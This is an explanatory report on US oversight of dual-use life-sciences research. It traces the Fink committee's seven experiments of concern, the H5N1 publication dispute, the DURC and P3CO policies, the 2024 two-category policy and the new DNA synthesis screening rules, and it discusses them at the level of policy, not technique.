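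The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will maintain both a list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them. It will also write the screening standards and test whether suppliers' software meets them. The government has therefore not chosen between a list and a test of function, and how much weight function gets will depend on what NIST writes.

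*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in the journal *Science*, reports that biologists and security experts gave the policy qualified praise. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but questioned whether NIST would have enough money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the 50-nucleotide minimum still leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without buying it.

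The policy does not bind people who work without federal funding. NTI supports combining two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier selling to US customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US requirements could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

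### Predicting function in 2025 and 2026

Gammack, writing from a DNA supplier's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, says that most screening software compares orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and that this becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence but keep its harmful function. Software that recognised function directly would help, but there is little public evidence that anyone has built a dependable version. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire listed a *Wired* story about Radical Numerics, a company that says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. The company's claim does not establish how often the model is wrong.

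The committee's forecast of decades or longer is now 16 years old, and AI has changed the field since, so treating the forecast as a current estimate would be unwise. The committee's distinction between a warning and a legal rule remains more useful, because a supplier can use an imperfect prediction to decide which orders need a closer look.

A regulator that wants to penalise suppliers for missing dangerous sequences needs criteria it can test. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) told the White House that officials can judge suppliers only on parts of screening that are clearly defined, measurable and covered by an existing test. Checking whether a sequence matches one on a list can meet that standard fairly easily. Predicting whether it would be harmful in a new organism can meet it only if NIST can assemble test cases with known answers, which have to come from experiments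 or expert judgement.

Mistakes also have more serious consequences under the new policy than they would have had under the yellow flag proposal. The 2010 committee wanted a flag to lead to a conversation with the customer, without immediately involving regulators or the police. Under the November policy, verified screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a false alarm could bring a legitimate researcher to the attention of law enforcement.

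## What are the seven experiments of concern, and how were they first used?

If an organism's name and gene sequence don't settle whether a project is dangerous, someone has to judge the experiment itself. Most US criteria for doing so derive from the work of a National Research Council committee chaired by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The committee met between April 2002 and January 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service. The National Academies published its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in 2004, and it is usually called the Fink report.

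The committee had to review the rules on dangerous biological research in government, universities and industry, and assess whether they could prevent destructive uses. It also had to recommend improvements that would still let legitimate research go ahead.

The committee distinguished two risks. Someone might steal a dangerous agent from a laboratory, or someone might use published results and techniques to make a pathogen with new properties. The select agent laws dealt with theft, but the committee found no body anywhere with the authority to assess a proposed experiment's potential for misuse before work began.

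To fill this gap, it recommended that scientists review any experiment that would:

1. demonstrate how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a disease agent resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent (better at causing disease), or make a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen more transmissible, within or between species;
5. change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
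6. help an agent evade diagnosis or detection;
7. make it possible to use a biological agent or toxin as a weapon.

The seven categories are defined by outcome and do not depend on a named organism. The committee gave a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus as an example of the first category and the synthesis of smallpox as an example of the seventh.

The committee wrote that the seven experiments "illustrate" the kinds of work that need discussion. It wanted a federal advisory committee to turn them into more detailed guidelines for local reviewers. It also expected to need more categories later, because these covered only microbes and their products. Nobody had yet tested whether two reviewers would apply the original seven in the same way.

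### Why the committee chose review over prohibition

The committee proposed using the biosafety committees that already existed at institutions receiving NIH money for genetic engineering. About 400 of these committees were registered with NIH. A scientist would indicate on the usual form whether a project fell into one of the seven categories, and the local committee would weigh the benefits against the dangers. The local committee would clear most projects and refer the difficult ones to NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The NIH director might make the final decision and could refuse permission.

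So some experiments might not go ahead, but the committee did not want to ban any category outright. Chapter 4 of the Fink report gives several reasons.

The categories overlap with ordinary research. Scientists do most experiments on disease-causing bacteria and viruses to find out what makes them harmful, and they need that knowledge to design vaccines and treatments. The committee feared that banning such experiments without assessing them would weaken the country's defences. Congress had also just increased biodefence funding, including $1.5 billion for NIH in 2003, which would pay for more experiments of this kind.

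Another reason is that the committee doubted anyone could write a rule that separated acceptable experiments from unacceptable ones. It considered three controversial papers: the Australian mousepox study, the synthesis of poliovirus, and a study of the complement system, part of the body's immune defences. Many scientists thought the poliovirus paper offered little to either virologists or terrorists. The other two carried more risk but had clearer benefits. The committee concluded that such judgements were "qualitative and case-by-case", and that even an expert in one field might misjudge work in another.

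It also worried that vague restrictions would drive scientists away from useful work. It opposed creating a class of "sensitive but unclassified" biology, and it wanted journals to decide voluntarily whether to publish risky results.

Gerald Parker, a former senior biodefence official, recalls in his Senate testimony, *Statement for the Record* (Parker, 2024), that the categories became known as the "Seven Deadly Sins". He describes them as experiments that nobody should perform without a compelling justification and stringent oversight. The committee that drew up the categories used milder wording, calling for informed scientists to discuss the experiments before anyone did them or, failing that, before anyone published them in full.

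The proposal relied on scientists to recognise a danger that, by the committee's own account, most had little experience of considering. The committee's first recommendation was therefore that professional societies teach biologists about dual use. The committee also acknowledged that its system would not stop a determined wrongdoer.

### Three different lists of seven

The committee recommended a national advisory board to keep the categories up to date. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research in 2007. The framework also had seven categories, but they differed from the committee's. Officials changed the list again for the 2012 DURC policy and kept that version in the 2014 policy.

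| Effect of the research | 2004: Fink committee | 2007: NSABB | 2012 and 2014: federal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeats vaccines or immunity | Shows how to make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupts immunity or an immunisation without clinical or agricultural justification | As in 2007, for a listed agent |
| Resists treatment | Confers resistance to useful antibiotics or antivirals | Confers resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments | As in 2007, for a listed agent |
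| Evades detection | Separate category | Part of the resistance category | Part of the resistance category |
| Does more harm | Makes a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Enhances the harmful consequences of an agent or toxin | As in 2007, for a listed agent |
| Spreads more easily | Increases transmissibility | Increases stability, transmissibility or the ability to disseminate the agent | As in 2007, for a listed agent |
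| Infects different hosts | Alters host range | Alters host range or tropism (the tissues an agent infects) | As in 2007, for a listed agent |
| Becomes usable as a weapon | Separate category, which includes stability in the environment | No separate category | No separate category |
| Makes hosts more vulnerable | No category | Enhances a host population's susceptibility | As in 2007, for a listed agent |
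| Creates new or vanished agents | No category, but smallpox synthesis counts as weaponisation | Generates a novel agent or toxin, or re-creates an eradicated or extinct agent | Re-creates an eradicated or extinct agent, if it is on the list |

The board merged detection with resistance and removed weaponisation, which made room for two new categories while keeping the total at seven. Asking scientists about weaponisation was awkward because it suggests a hostile purpose that legitimate researchers would deny having. The board instead grouped transmissibility with physical properties that matter to a weapon, such as stability, which a reviewer can assess without accusing anyone.

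The new category on susceptibility covers research that weakens the defences of people, animals or crops without changing the microbe. The board also widened "virulence" to "harmful consequences", a phrase that fits toxins better.

The exception for clinical or agricultural justification narrowed the immunity category. Doctors sometimes suppress a patient's immune system on purpose, for example after an organ transplant, and without the exception the category could have covered research on such treatments. Because of the exception, reviewers must consider the purpose of the research as well as its expected result.

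The biggest change in 2012 was the removal of novel agents. Officials had decided to cover only research on 15 named agents, and such a list cannot include an organism that nobody has made. The category still covered agents that were eradicated or extinct in nature, but the only ones on the list were the two smallpox viruses, rinderpest virus and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The restriction to named agents also removed the Fink committee's concern about making a harmless microbe virulent.

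Officials also changed the definition of DURC in 2012. The board's 2007 definition covered research that someone could directly misapply to pose a threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or equipment. The new one required a "significant threat with broad potential consequences", so a result that might help someone commit a small, local crime could meet the board's definition but probably not the government's.

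### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

The 2007 framework was only advice, and for almost five years no government-wide policy put it into effect. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had obtained a similar result with a different virus. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

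The government asked NSABB to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 officials announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals' editors said they would consider this if the government found a way to give the full results to scientists who needed them.

Members of the board argued that a form of H5N1 that spread easily between people could cause an exceptionally deadly pandemic. They thought the public could learn from the conclusions that the danger was real, and that few people needed to know how to reproduce the viruses. Other critics were more worried about accidents, which redacting a paper would not prevent.

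Supporters of publication replied that the details would help health officials monitor H5N1, which was already evolving in birds, and that other scientists needed them to check the findings. Many people had already seen the manuscripts or heard the results, so it might be too late to keep them secret. Secrecy might also be unfair to countries affected by bird flu, which had supplied virus samples and expected to share in what researchers learned from them.

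In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year. The World Health Organization held a meeting in February, and most participants favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions and this time supported publication. The vote was unanimous on Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 on Fouchier's, which the board wanted revised further. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

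The board said the revised papers did not appear to give anyone the immediate means to endanger public health. Early accounts had led many people to believe that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died, but Fouchier's team had made clear that they did not. The board had also heard new evidence that the details could help with surveillance, and it feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation on flu. Officials had not found a workable way to share the details only with approved scientists.

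Board member Michael Osterholm disputed this account. He complained to NIH that officials had arranged the March meeting to favour publication, with too few independent speakers on the risks. The new information was relevant, so his letter doesn't show that the majority was wrong. But the six votes against Fouchier's paper show that well-informed reviewers could disagree about the same manuscript.

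Both teams had set out to learn whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, so their work clearly belonged in the transmissibility category. The reviewers disagreed mainly about how much damage the information could do, who would benefit from it and whether anyone could still contain it.

The dispute also confirmed a warning in the Fink report, which had argued for early review because scientists often share results before they submit a paper. By the time NSABB saw the manuscripts, the viruses existed and the conference audience had heard about them. A reviewer of the proposals could have suggested a different design or extra precautions, or advised NIH not to fund the work.

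### The combined test of 2012

Federal officials issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* on March 29, 2012, the day NSABB began its second meeting. The policy required agencies to look for DURC in new proposals and progress reports, long before results would be submitted to a journal. It does not mention the two papers.

An agency had to apply three tests in order:

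1. Does the project involve one of the 15 listed agents and toxins?
2. Does it produce, aim to produce or seem reasonably anticipated to produce one of the seven effects?
3. Could someone directly misapply the resulting knowledge, information, products or technologies to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences?

A project was DURC only if the answer to all three was yes.

The first test requires little judgement. All 15 entries were already select agents. Officials described them as posing the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, with the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. They included the anthrax and plague bacteria, Ebola and Marburg viruses, foot-and-mouth disease virus and botulinum toxin. Thirteen of the 15 also became the first Tier 1 select agents later in 2012. The other two were highly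 pathogenic avian influenza virus, which includes H5N1, and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. Officials may have added these two because of concern about flu research, but the policy gives no separate reason.

Under the second test, reviewers predict a project's result, and under the third, they judge how serious that result would be. A project can pass one and fail the other. For example, scientists who adapt a listed virus to infect laboratory mice change its host range, but a reviewer might decide that this would be of no use to an attacker. The H5N1 studies would easily have passed the first two tests, and the arguments of that winter would then have come up under the third.

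A project found to be DURC could continue, but the agency had to assess its risks and benefits and agree on a plan with the researchers to reduce the risks. The plan might involve changing the experiment, adding security, testing whether existing drugs worked against the agent, or deciding in advance how to publish the results. If these measures were not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redactions, have the work classified or withdraw its funding.

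Officials gave agencies 60 days to count the projects that met the first test and those that met the first two, and 90 days to report how many were DURC. An agency could search its grants for 15 names in that time, but it would have struggled to check every life-sciences project it funded for seven possible effects.

### What the 2014 policy added

The 2012 policy made funding agencies responsible for most of the oversight, although they learn about a project mainly from proposals and annual reports. In September 2014 the government added the *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern*. It required universities and other research institutions to review projects as well, because officials reasoned that institutions know their own laboratories best. The policy took effect a year later.

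The policy kept the same agents, effects and definition of DURC but changed who applied them. It covered any US institution that received federal money for life sciences and worked with any of the 15 agents, even if a private sponsor paid for that work. Foreign institutions had to comply only if federal money supported their research on a listed agent.

The principal investigator had to notify an institutional review committee as soon as a project involved one of the 15 agents, and say whether any of the seven effects applied. The committee needed at least five members, and anyone involved in the project could not take part in its review. The committee checked whether the project involved a listed agent, made the final decision on whether any of the effects applied, and then decided whether the work was DURC.

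If a project met the first two tests, the institution had to tell its funding agency within 30 days of the review, whether or not the committee called it DURC, so the agency could see and question some of the negative decisions. If the work was DURC, the institution had 90 days to draft a plan to reduce the risks, and the research was not supposed to go ahead until the agency approved the plan. The committee reviewed the plan at least once a year. An institution that broke the rules could lose funding for the project and for its other life-sciences research.

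In the draft policy, scientists only had to report which agents they used. After asking the public about the idea, the government also required them to assess the effects in the final version. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reports that nine of the 14 comments on this question supported the change. Institutions that already worked this way said it helped both sides understand dual-use risks. Four comments opposed it because the judgement was subjective and scientists might lack the expertise to make it.

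Unlike the select agent regulations, which exempted small amounts, the DURC policy applied to any amount of botulinum toxin. It did not apply to weakened strains that select agent regulators had officially excluded. The Federal Select Agent Program supplied the agent names and exclusions but did not run the DURC policy.

### Why the government kept to 15 agents

Both the Fink committee and NSABB had recommended outcome categories that applied to any organism. Officials kept the outcomes but applied them only to research with a short list of agents. The Office of Science and Technology Policy explained in 2014 that reviewing DURC would be new to many institutions, so the government wanted to begin with a "well-defined subset" of research. It promised to consider a wider scope once institutions had some experience.

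The reason is plausible, since several commenters doubted that institutions had the expertise to recognise DURC, and some expected decisions to vary between institutions. A short list confined the difficult judgements to laboratories that already handled select agents and were used to close oversight. It also made clear that every other laboratory could ignore the policy.

Eleven of the 18 comments on scope favoured the government's proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favoured a wider one. But research institutions had sent 20 of the 38 comments on the draft as a whole, and they would bear the burden of any expansion, so the count is better evidence of likely resistance to a wider policy than of its merits. One institution that already reviewed all its recombinant DNA and high-containment research for dual use said a wider policy would add no burden.

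One commenter proposed dropping the agent list and reviewing any research that met one of the seven categories. This was close to what the Fink committee had suggested ten years earlier. The committee had imagined adding a question to an existing form about whether the work fit a category, and most biologists could quickly answer no. The same rule would be burdensome if every no also needed a written justification and a meeting.

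The government had also asked whether to cover in silico experiments, which use only computation. Two comments supported the idea and two asked for guidance on how to review such work. The final policy applied only to research that directly involved a listed agent, so it did not cover purely computational studies, even those about anthrax.

Parker told the Senate in 2024 that the DURC policies had "a limited scope" because they covered only 15 agents and toxins. That limit was already apparent in October 2014, when the government paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, less than a month after releasing the institutional policy. Officials evidently thought some work on the two coronaviruses was risky enough to stop, but the new policy would not have required anyone to review it for dual use because neither virus was among the 15.

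The Fink committee had wanted to educate biologists in general, but institutions had to provide DURC training only for people who worked with the 15 listed agents. A scientist who unexpectedly made an unlisted virus more dangerous, as the Australian team had done, was therefore less likely to have been trained in what to do next.

Officials knew the list was incomplete. The 2014 policy warns institutions that research outside its scope "may also constitute DURC" and encourages them to look for it. But any extra reviews were voluntary and outside the federal process, so institutions did not have to report the results to funders or get their approval for a plan.

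Starting with 15 agents was a reasonable way to introduce an unfamiliar kind of review, but keeping the same 15 for a decade is harder to justify. The government announced a wider list only in May 2024, when it also added a separate category for research that could create pandemic pathogens.

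## How did the 2024 policy sort research into two categories?

In May 2024, the White House issued the *Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* to replace three older policies. Category 1 covered research that combined a listed agent with a listed outcome, as in 2012, but its list of agents was much longer. It mainly addressed the misuse of results. Category 2 had no fixed list and addressed pathogens that could start a pandemic. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, and the government replaced it in 2026.

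### From the 2014 pause to the 2024 policy

Category 2 grew out of the dispute over the H5N1 papers. In February 2013, the health department began requiring a special review before it would fund work expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. According to Epstein, every later policy copied the structure of that review. Each one defined the research that needed extra scrutiny, set conditions for projects to meet, and gave the review to officials above the funding agency.

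In 2014, federal laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria they believed were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. These incidents raised the question of what would happen if a laboratory made a similar mistake with a pandemic virus, although none of them involved making a pathogen more dangerous. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of pathogens that could cause a pandemic until someone had measured the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered that the research was safe and essential, and that nobody could weigh its risks and benefits accurately because the results were so often unexpected.

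On October 17, 2014, the White House paused federal funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals by the respiratory route. The head of an agency could exempt work urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause combined a list of viruses with a list of outcomes, and a project had to meet both tests to be covered.

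In May 2016, NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, proposed dropping the named viruses. It recommended extra review for any project reasonably anticipated to generate a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whatever organism the scientists started with. Epstein considers this a significant advance because, for the first time, the definition depended on the risk of what an experiment would produce.

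The White House adopted most of NSABB's definition in January 2017, in guidance on potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight (P3CO). The health department put the guidance into practice that December, which ended the pause for research it funded. No other department set up a review, so the pause continued for research that other departments funded.

The health department evaluated only four projects under P3CO in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the parts of another that fell outside the definition, and refused the fourth. Epstein compares this with a survey by Gillum and colleagues, in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might generate an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution, and some may have understood the term too broadly. If they understood it correctly,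 most of this research was going ahead without P3CO review.

The Covid-19 pandemic turned the definition into a political issue. NIH had decided that neither the pause nor P3CO applied to a grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. As a precaution, it required the researchers to stop and report back if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who directed NIH's infectious disease institute, argued over whether NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. Epstein points out that Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required P3CO review. He adds that P3CO left enough room for judgement to allow NIH's decision, though others might disagree with it.

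Inglesby and Lipsitch had already asked the government to publish its reviews in advance and have senior officials sign off on approvals, in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020). In February 2022, the government asked NSABB to examine both the DURC policies and P3CO (Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues, *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, 2023). In December 2022, Congress passed a law that called for consistent review of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens.

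In early 2023, NSABB advised the government to cover pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or virulent, and to end P3CO's automatic exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. It also recommended applying DURC review to any pathogen or toxin, not just the 15 on the list. In the 2024 policy, the White House largely followed the advice on pandemic pathogens, but it lengthened the DURC list instead of abolishing it.

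### The tests side by side

A project had to meet all three tests in a category. If it met the tests for both categories, it went into Category 2.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | On the policy's list | Has pandemic potential, or is expected to gain it |
| Outcome | Any of nine outcomes | Any of four outcomes or actions |
| Judgement | The research is DURC | The resulting pathogen may pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security |
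| Federal review | Funding agency | Funding agency and the department above it |
| Progress reports | Every year | Every six months |

The principal investigator checked the agent and the likely outcome against the policy's categories, then told the funding agency and the institution if both seemed to fit. The institution's review committee confirmed the assessment and made the final judgement, which the agency verified. The committee could wait until the agency had judged the proposal scientifically worth funding, so it did not have to review proposals that failed on scientific merit.

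### Category 1: a longer list of agents

The list included every select agent, which brought in plant pathogens for the first time. It also included all Risk Group 4 pathogens and most Risk Group 3 pathogens, as classified under the system NIH uses to rank organisms by the danger they pose to people. Pathogens in both groups cause serious or lethal disease. Doctors usually cannot prevent or treat the diseases caused by Risk Group 4 pathogens, while a vaccine or treatment may exist for those caused by Risk Group 3.

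The United States Government's *Implementation Guidance* (2024) turned these sources into a checklist with 92 entries, some of which cover a whole genus. The 2012 list had 15 entries. The new list includes the MERS and SARS viruses, which the earlier DURC policies had left out.

The list also covered some pathogens it did not name. If NIH had not assigned a human pathogen to a Risk Group, the policy applied when the standard federal safety manual recommended one of the two highest levels of laboratory containment. If a pathogen was too new for the manual, the institution had to assess its risk and choose the containment level itself, so choosing one of those two levels could bring a new virus within Category 1.

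Officials left out several Risk Group 3 pathogens, including HIV, the tuberculosis bacterium, the milder of the two main types of mpox virus, and the fungi that cause Valley fever and histoplasmosis. The guidance explains that several factors generally limit the risk from these pathogens. Multiple classes of drugs may treat them, they may be hard to grow or alter, or they may combine low transmissibility or virulence with high immunity in the population. HIV and tuberculosis kill a great many people each year, so officials were clearly judging pathogens by how much worse an experiment or a misused result could make things, not by the harm they already do.

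The milder mpox virus was excluded from Category 1 unless someone deliberately gave it genetic material for the virulence factors of the more dangerous type. The select agent regulations use the same approach for hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses.

### Category 1: nine outcomes and a judgement

The research also had to be reasonably anticipated to do at least one of the following:

1. make a pathogen more transmissible, within or between species;
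2. make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe virulent;
3. make a toxin more poisonous, or produce a new toxin;
4. make an agent more stable in the environment or easier to spread;
5. change the hosts or tissues that an agent affects;
6. make an agent harder to detect by standard methods;
7. make an agent more resistant to drugs, vaccines or other protection;
8. help an agent overcome existing immunity;
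9. make a population more susceptible to an agent.

Most of these outcomes come from the 2012 list of seven. Officials again separated detection from resistance, as the Fink committee had done in 2004, and gave toxins a separate outcome. They moved the re-creation of extinct agents to Category 2. The outcomes on detection, resistance and immunity applied only to agents that affect people or animals, so a plant pathogen made resistant to treatment would not qualify under the resistance outcome.

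A project with a listed agent and a listed outcome still wasn't Category 1 unless reviewers also judged it to be DURC. The 2012 definition covered research whose results someone could "directly" misapply to pose a significant threat with "broad" potential consequences. The 2024 definition dropped both words and covered research whose results someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy potentially expanded the amount of research that counted as DURC.

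In a hypothetical example from the guidance, researchers study how fleas pass the plague bacterium to rodents, hoping to control the disease. They expect some of the strains they make to spread more easily. Because the bacterium is a select agent and greater transmissibility is a listed outcome, the investigator refers the project to the institution's committee.

The investigator also considers Category 2, since plague caused pandemics in the past, but rules it out because modern medicine and public health would stop the disease from spreading uncontrollably. The committee must then decide whether the study is DURC. The guidance doesn't give the answer, but it suggests ways to lower the risk, such as tighter security or weakened strains.

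### Category 2: an agent defined by what it can do

Category 2 also began with the agent, but its test did not depend on the agent's name. The policy defined a pathogen with pandemic potential as one "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in a human population" and likely to cause moderate to severe disease or death. This set a lower threshold than P3CO, which had required a pathogen to be highly transmissible and highly virulent.

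The starting organism did not need to infect people, let alone have pandemic potential, as long as researchers could reasonably expect the result to have that potential. People had often misread P3CO's term, "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", to mean an existing pandemic pathogen that someone had made worse. Officials changed the name to "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential" (PEPP) to make clear that any pathogen could be the starting point. A PEPP had to result from an experiment, so even a very dangerous virus taken from nature did not qualify.

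The guidance offers a benchmark for uncontrollable spread, which is that each infected person passes the disease to more than one other on average. For severity, it suggests looking at the share of patients who go to hospital or die. It then applies these measures to several viruses:

| Virus | Pandemic potential before any alteration? | Reasons in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| SARS virus | Yes | Each case led to about three more without control measures; nearly 10 percent of patients died |
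| Covid-19 virus, early 2020 | Yes | Almost no immunity and no effective countermeasures; about 5 percent of confirmed US cases died |
| Covid-19 virus, May 2024 | No | Widespread immunity, vaccines and treatments |
| Ebola virus | No | Often kills more than 30 percent of patients, but spreads mainly by direct contact and has never caused a pandemic |
| H5N1 and related bird flu viruses | No | Can be severe, but rarely pass between people |

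The Covid-19 virus lost its pandemic potential largely because people had become better protected against it. A pathogen's classification might therefore change during a five-year grant, so a laboratory could not settle it once, as it could with a select agent.

The guidance cites an estimate that each Ebola case leads to about two more, which is above the benchmark. Public health measures contained SARS in 2003, as they have contained Ebola outbreaks. Officials still classified the two viruses differently, based on how each one spreads and on the history of past outbreaks. Reasonable experts could have reached the opposite conclusion about Ebola from the same figures.

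The research then had to be reasonably anticipated to make the pathogen more transmissible or virulent in people, or better at evading human immunity. Alternatively, it could involve making, using or transferring an extinct pandemic pathogen or a previously identified PEPP, even if the researchers did not plan to enhance anything.

The provision on extinct pathogens was close to a short agent list. A footnote in the policy named the two smallpox viruses and the 1918 influenza virus. The guidance issued the same day added the H2N2 influenza virus that circulated from 1957 to 1968.

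Finally, reviewers had to decide whether the resulting pathogen might pose a significant threat. If so, a panel from the funding agency's parent department reviewed the project. The panel had to find, among other things, that the potential benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the same question as well.

Research on the same virus could fall into either category. An experiment expected to make H5N1 spread more easily between people, which was the fear behind the 2011 dispute, would be Category 2. Other enhancements of H5N1 might be Category 1 because of the danger to birds and livestock.

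Some experiments fell into neither category. Suppose that barn fever, the invented livestock virus, is not on the list. A project that made it spread rapidly between herds would fall outside Category 1, and also outside Category 2, which considers only human disease. The policy probably would not have covered the mousepox and horsepox experiments either, even with US funding, because neither virus was on the list or seemed likely to cause a human pandemic.

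### Surveillance and vaccine research

Category 2 "typically" did not include surveillance, developing and producing vaccines, or developing drugs against viruses already in circulation. Surveillance includes collecting samples from patients, sequencing them and studying the basic properties of a virus without enhancing it. The guidance gives examples of projects that would need no review, such as tracking new variants of the Covid-19 virus and making weakened strains for a bird flu vaccine.

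NSABB had offered surveillance and vaccine work as examples of research that would not normally need review. In 2017, P3CO turned these examples into exemptions, so work that enhanced a pathogen during vaccine development did not need review, however dangerous the pathogen became. The 2024 policy reversed this by making such work only "typically" exempt, and scientists had to refer a project if they expected it to produce a PEPP.

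The guidance illustrates this with a study of seasonal flu. A researcher wants to weaken the virus for use in a vaccine by changing how it interacts with the body's immune defences, but recognises that the change could instead produce a virus that evades immunity and causes worse disease. Seasonal flu already spreads easily, so the result could be a PEPP.

Seasonal flu is not on the Category 1 list, and most research on it needs no special review. A rule based only on the organism or the purpose of the work would not cover this project. Under Category 2, the investigator refers it to the institution's committee because of what it might produce. If the committee and the funding agency agree that it belongs in Category 2, the department reviews it before the experiments start.

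### "Reasonably anticipated"

Both categories used the phrase "reasonably anticipated" to specify how likely an outcome had to be. An outcome met this standard if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They did not need to be confident that it would happen, but a technically possible yet highly unlikely outcome did not count.

The guidance states that the chance can be below 50 percent. Its example is an experiment on pandemic influenza that experts think will most likely weaken the virus but could make it more transmissible. This experiment needs Category 2 review. The investigator does not have to consult other experts but must consider the range of views they would probably hold.

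Some scientists had objected to the phrase in earlier policies, arguing that they could not know an experiment's result before doing it. Epstein replies that a policy meant to prevent harm has to rely on prediction, because it makes no sense to finish a project to find out whether it should have started. This is a good answer to the demand for certainty, but it doesn't help two reviewers who agree that the chance is about 2 percent and disagree about whether that is trivial.

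The policy set no numerical threshold for probability and used the same standard for every outcome. A small chance of creating a pandemic virus could matter more than an even chance of making a minor plant disease slightly worse. The guidance's influenza example mentions how serious an accident would be, so reviewers might have accepted a lower probability when the potential harm was greater, but the definition contained no instruction to do so.

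If an experiment unexpectedly met the definition of either category, investigators had to stop, notify the institution and the funding agency, and wait for a review.

### "No, or only minor, modification"

This phrase in the definition of DURC referred to how much work a wrongdoer would have to do to misuse the results, not to the size of the genetic change in the organism. A paper might describe a small genetic change that would be useless to an attacker without years of further research.

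The guidance gives reviewers questions instead of a threshold:

- Could someone misuse the results soon, or only in the distant future?
- Would misuse require great technical skill, or expensive or scarce materials?
- Would the results have to be combined with other information, and is that information easy to get?
- Has anyone already published similar results?

These questions make the judgement more orderly, but a committee's members could answer all of them and still disagree about whether the remaining work was minor. The answers also go out of date. A result that only a few specialists could use in 2024 might later need little further work if equipment becomes cheaper or someone publishes the missing step.

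### "Significant threat"

The threat in Category 1 could be to public health, crops, animals, the environment, equipment or national security, while Category 2 was limited to threats to public health, health systems' capacity to function, or national security.

For Category 2, the guidance gives a fairly concrete example of a significant threat: patients with moderate to severe disease overwhelm the nation's hospitals. Reviewers were to consider how widely the pathogen could spread, how ill it would make people, how many were already immune, and whether vaccines or drugs would work. These factors also help define pandemic potential, so reviewers partly repeated an earlier assessment. The guidance nonetheless says research with a pandemic pathogen may not always pose a significant threat.

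For Category 1, reviewers had to compare very different harms, such as a disease that kills a few people and one that ruins a major crop. The guidance says to give more weight to results that could harm large populations, cause public panic or require a costly response. It also advises reviewers to consider whether countermeasures exist. In its hypothetical yellow fever study, a committee might decide that resistance to experimental drugs is not a concern, because doctors have no approved drug that could stop working.

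### Praise and criticism

The Dispatch praised the policy for balancing the risk of research accidents against the risk of being unprepared for the next pandemic. Parker, the former biodefence official, told the Senate in July 2024 that it was "a step in the right direction".

Epstein found a serious omission in the conditions for Category 2 projects, which dropped a requirement from earlier policies. The 2013 rules on H5N1 had allowed scientists to create an enhanced virus only if it could also arise through natural evolution. P3CO relaxed this slightly, requiring the pathogen to be a "credible source" of a future human pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle because it stopped scientists from building a pathogen they had dreamed up out of the blue. Research on a pathogen that would almost certainly never exist outside the project offers little protection, and the pathogen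 could hurt people mainly by escaping from the laboratory or being misused.

The 2024 policy dropped this condition, which had given reviewers a separate reason to refuse such a project. They could still refuse it if the benefits didn't justify the risks, and a defender could say that the department's panel would do so. But the policy referred to "potential benefits" without requiring them to be specific and likely, so reviewers might accept a vague promise of new knowledge as justification for almost any risk. Epstein had warned about similar wording in NSABB's 2016 proposal.

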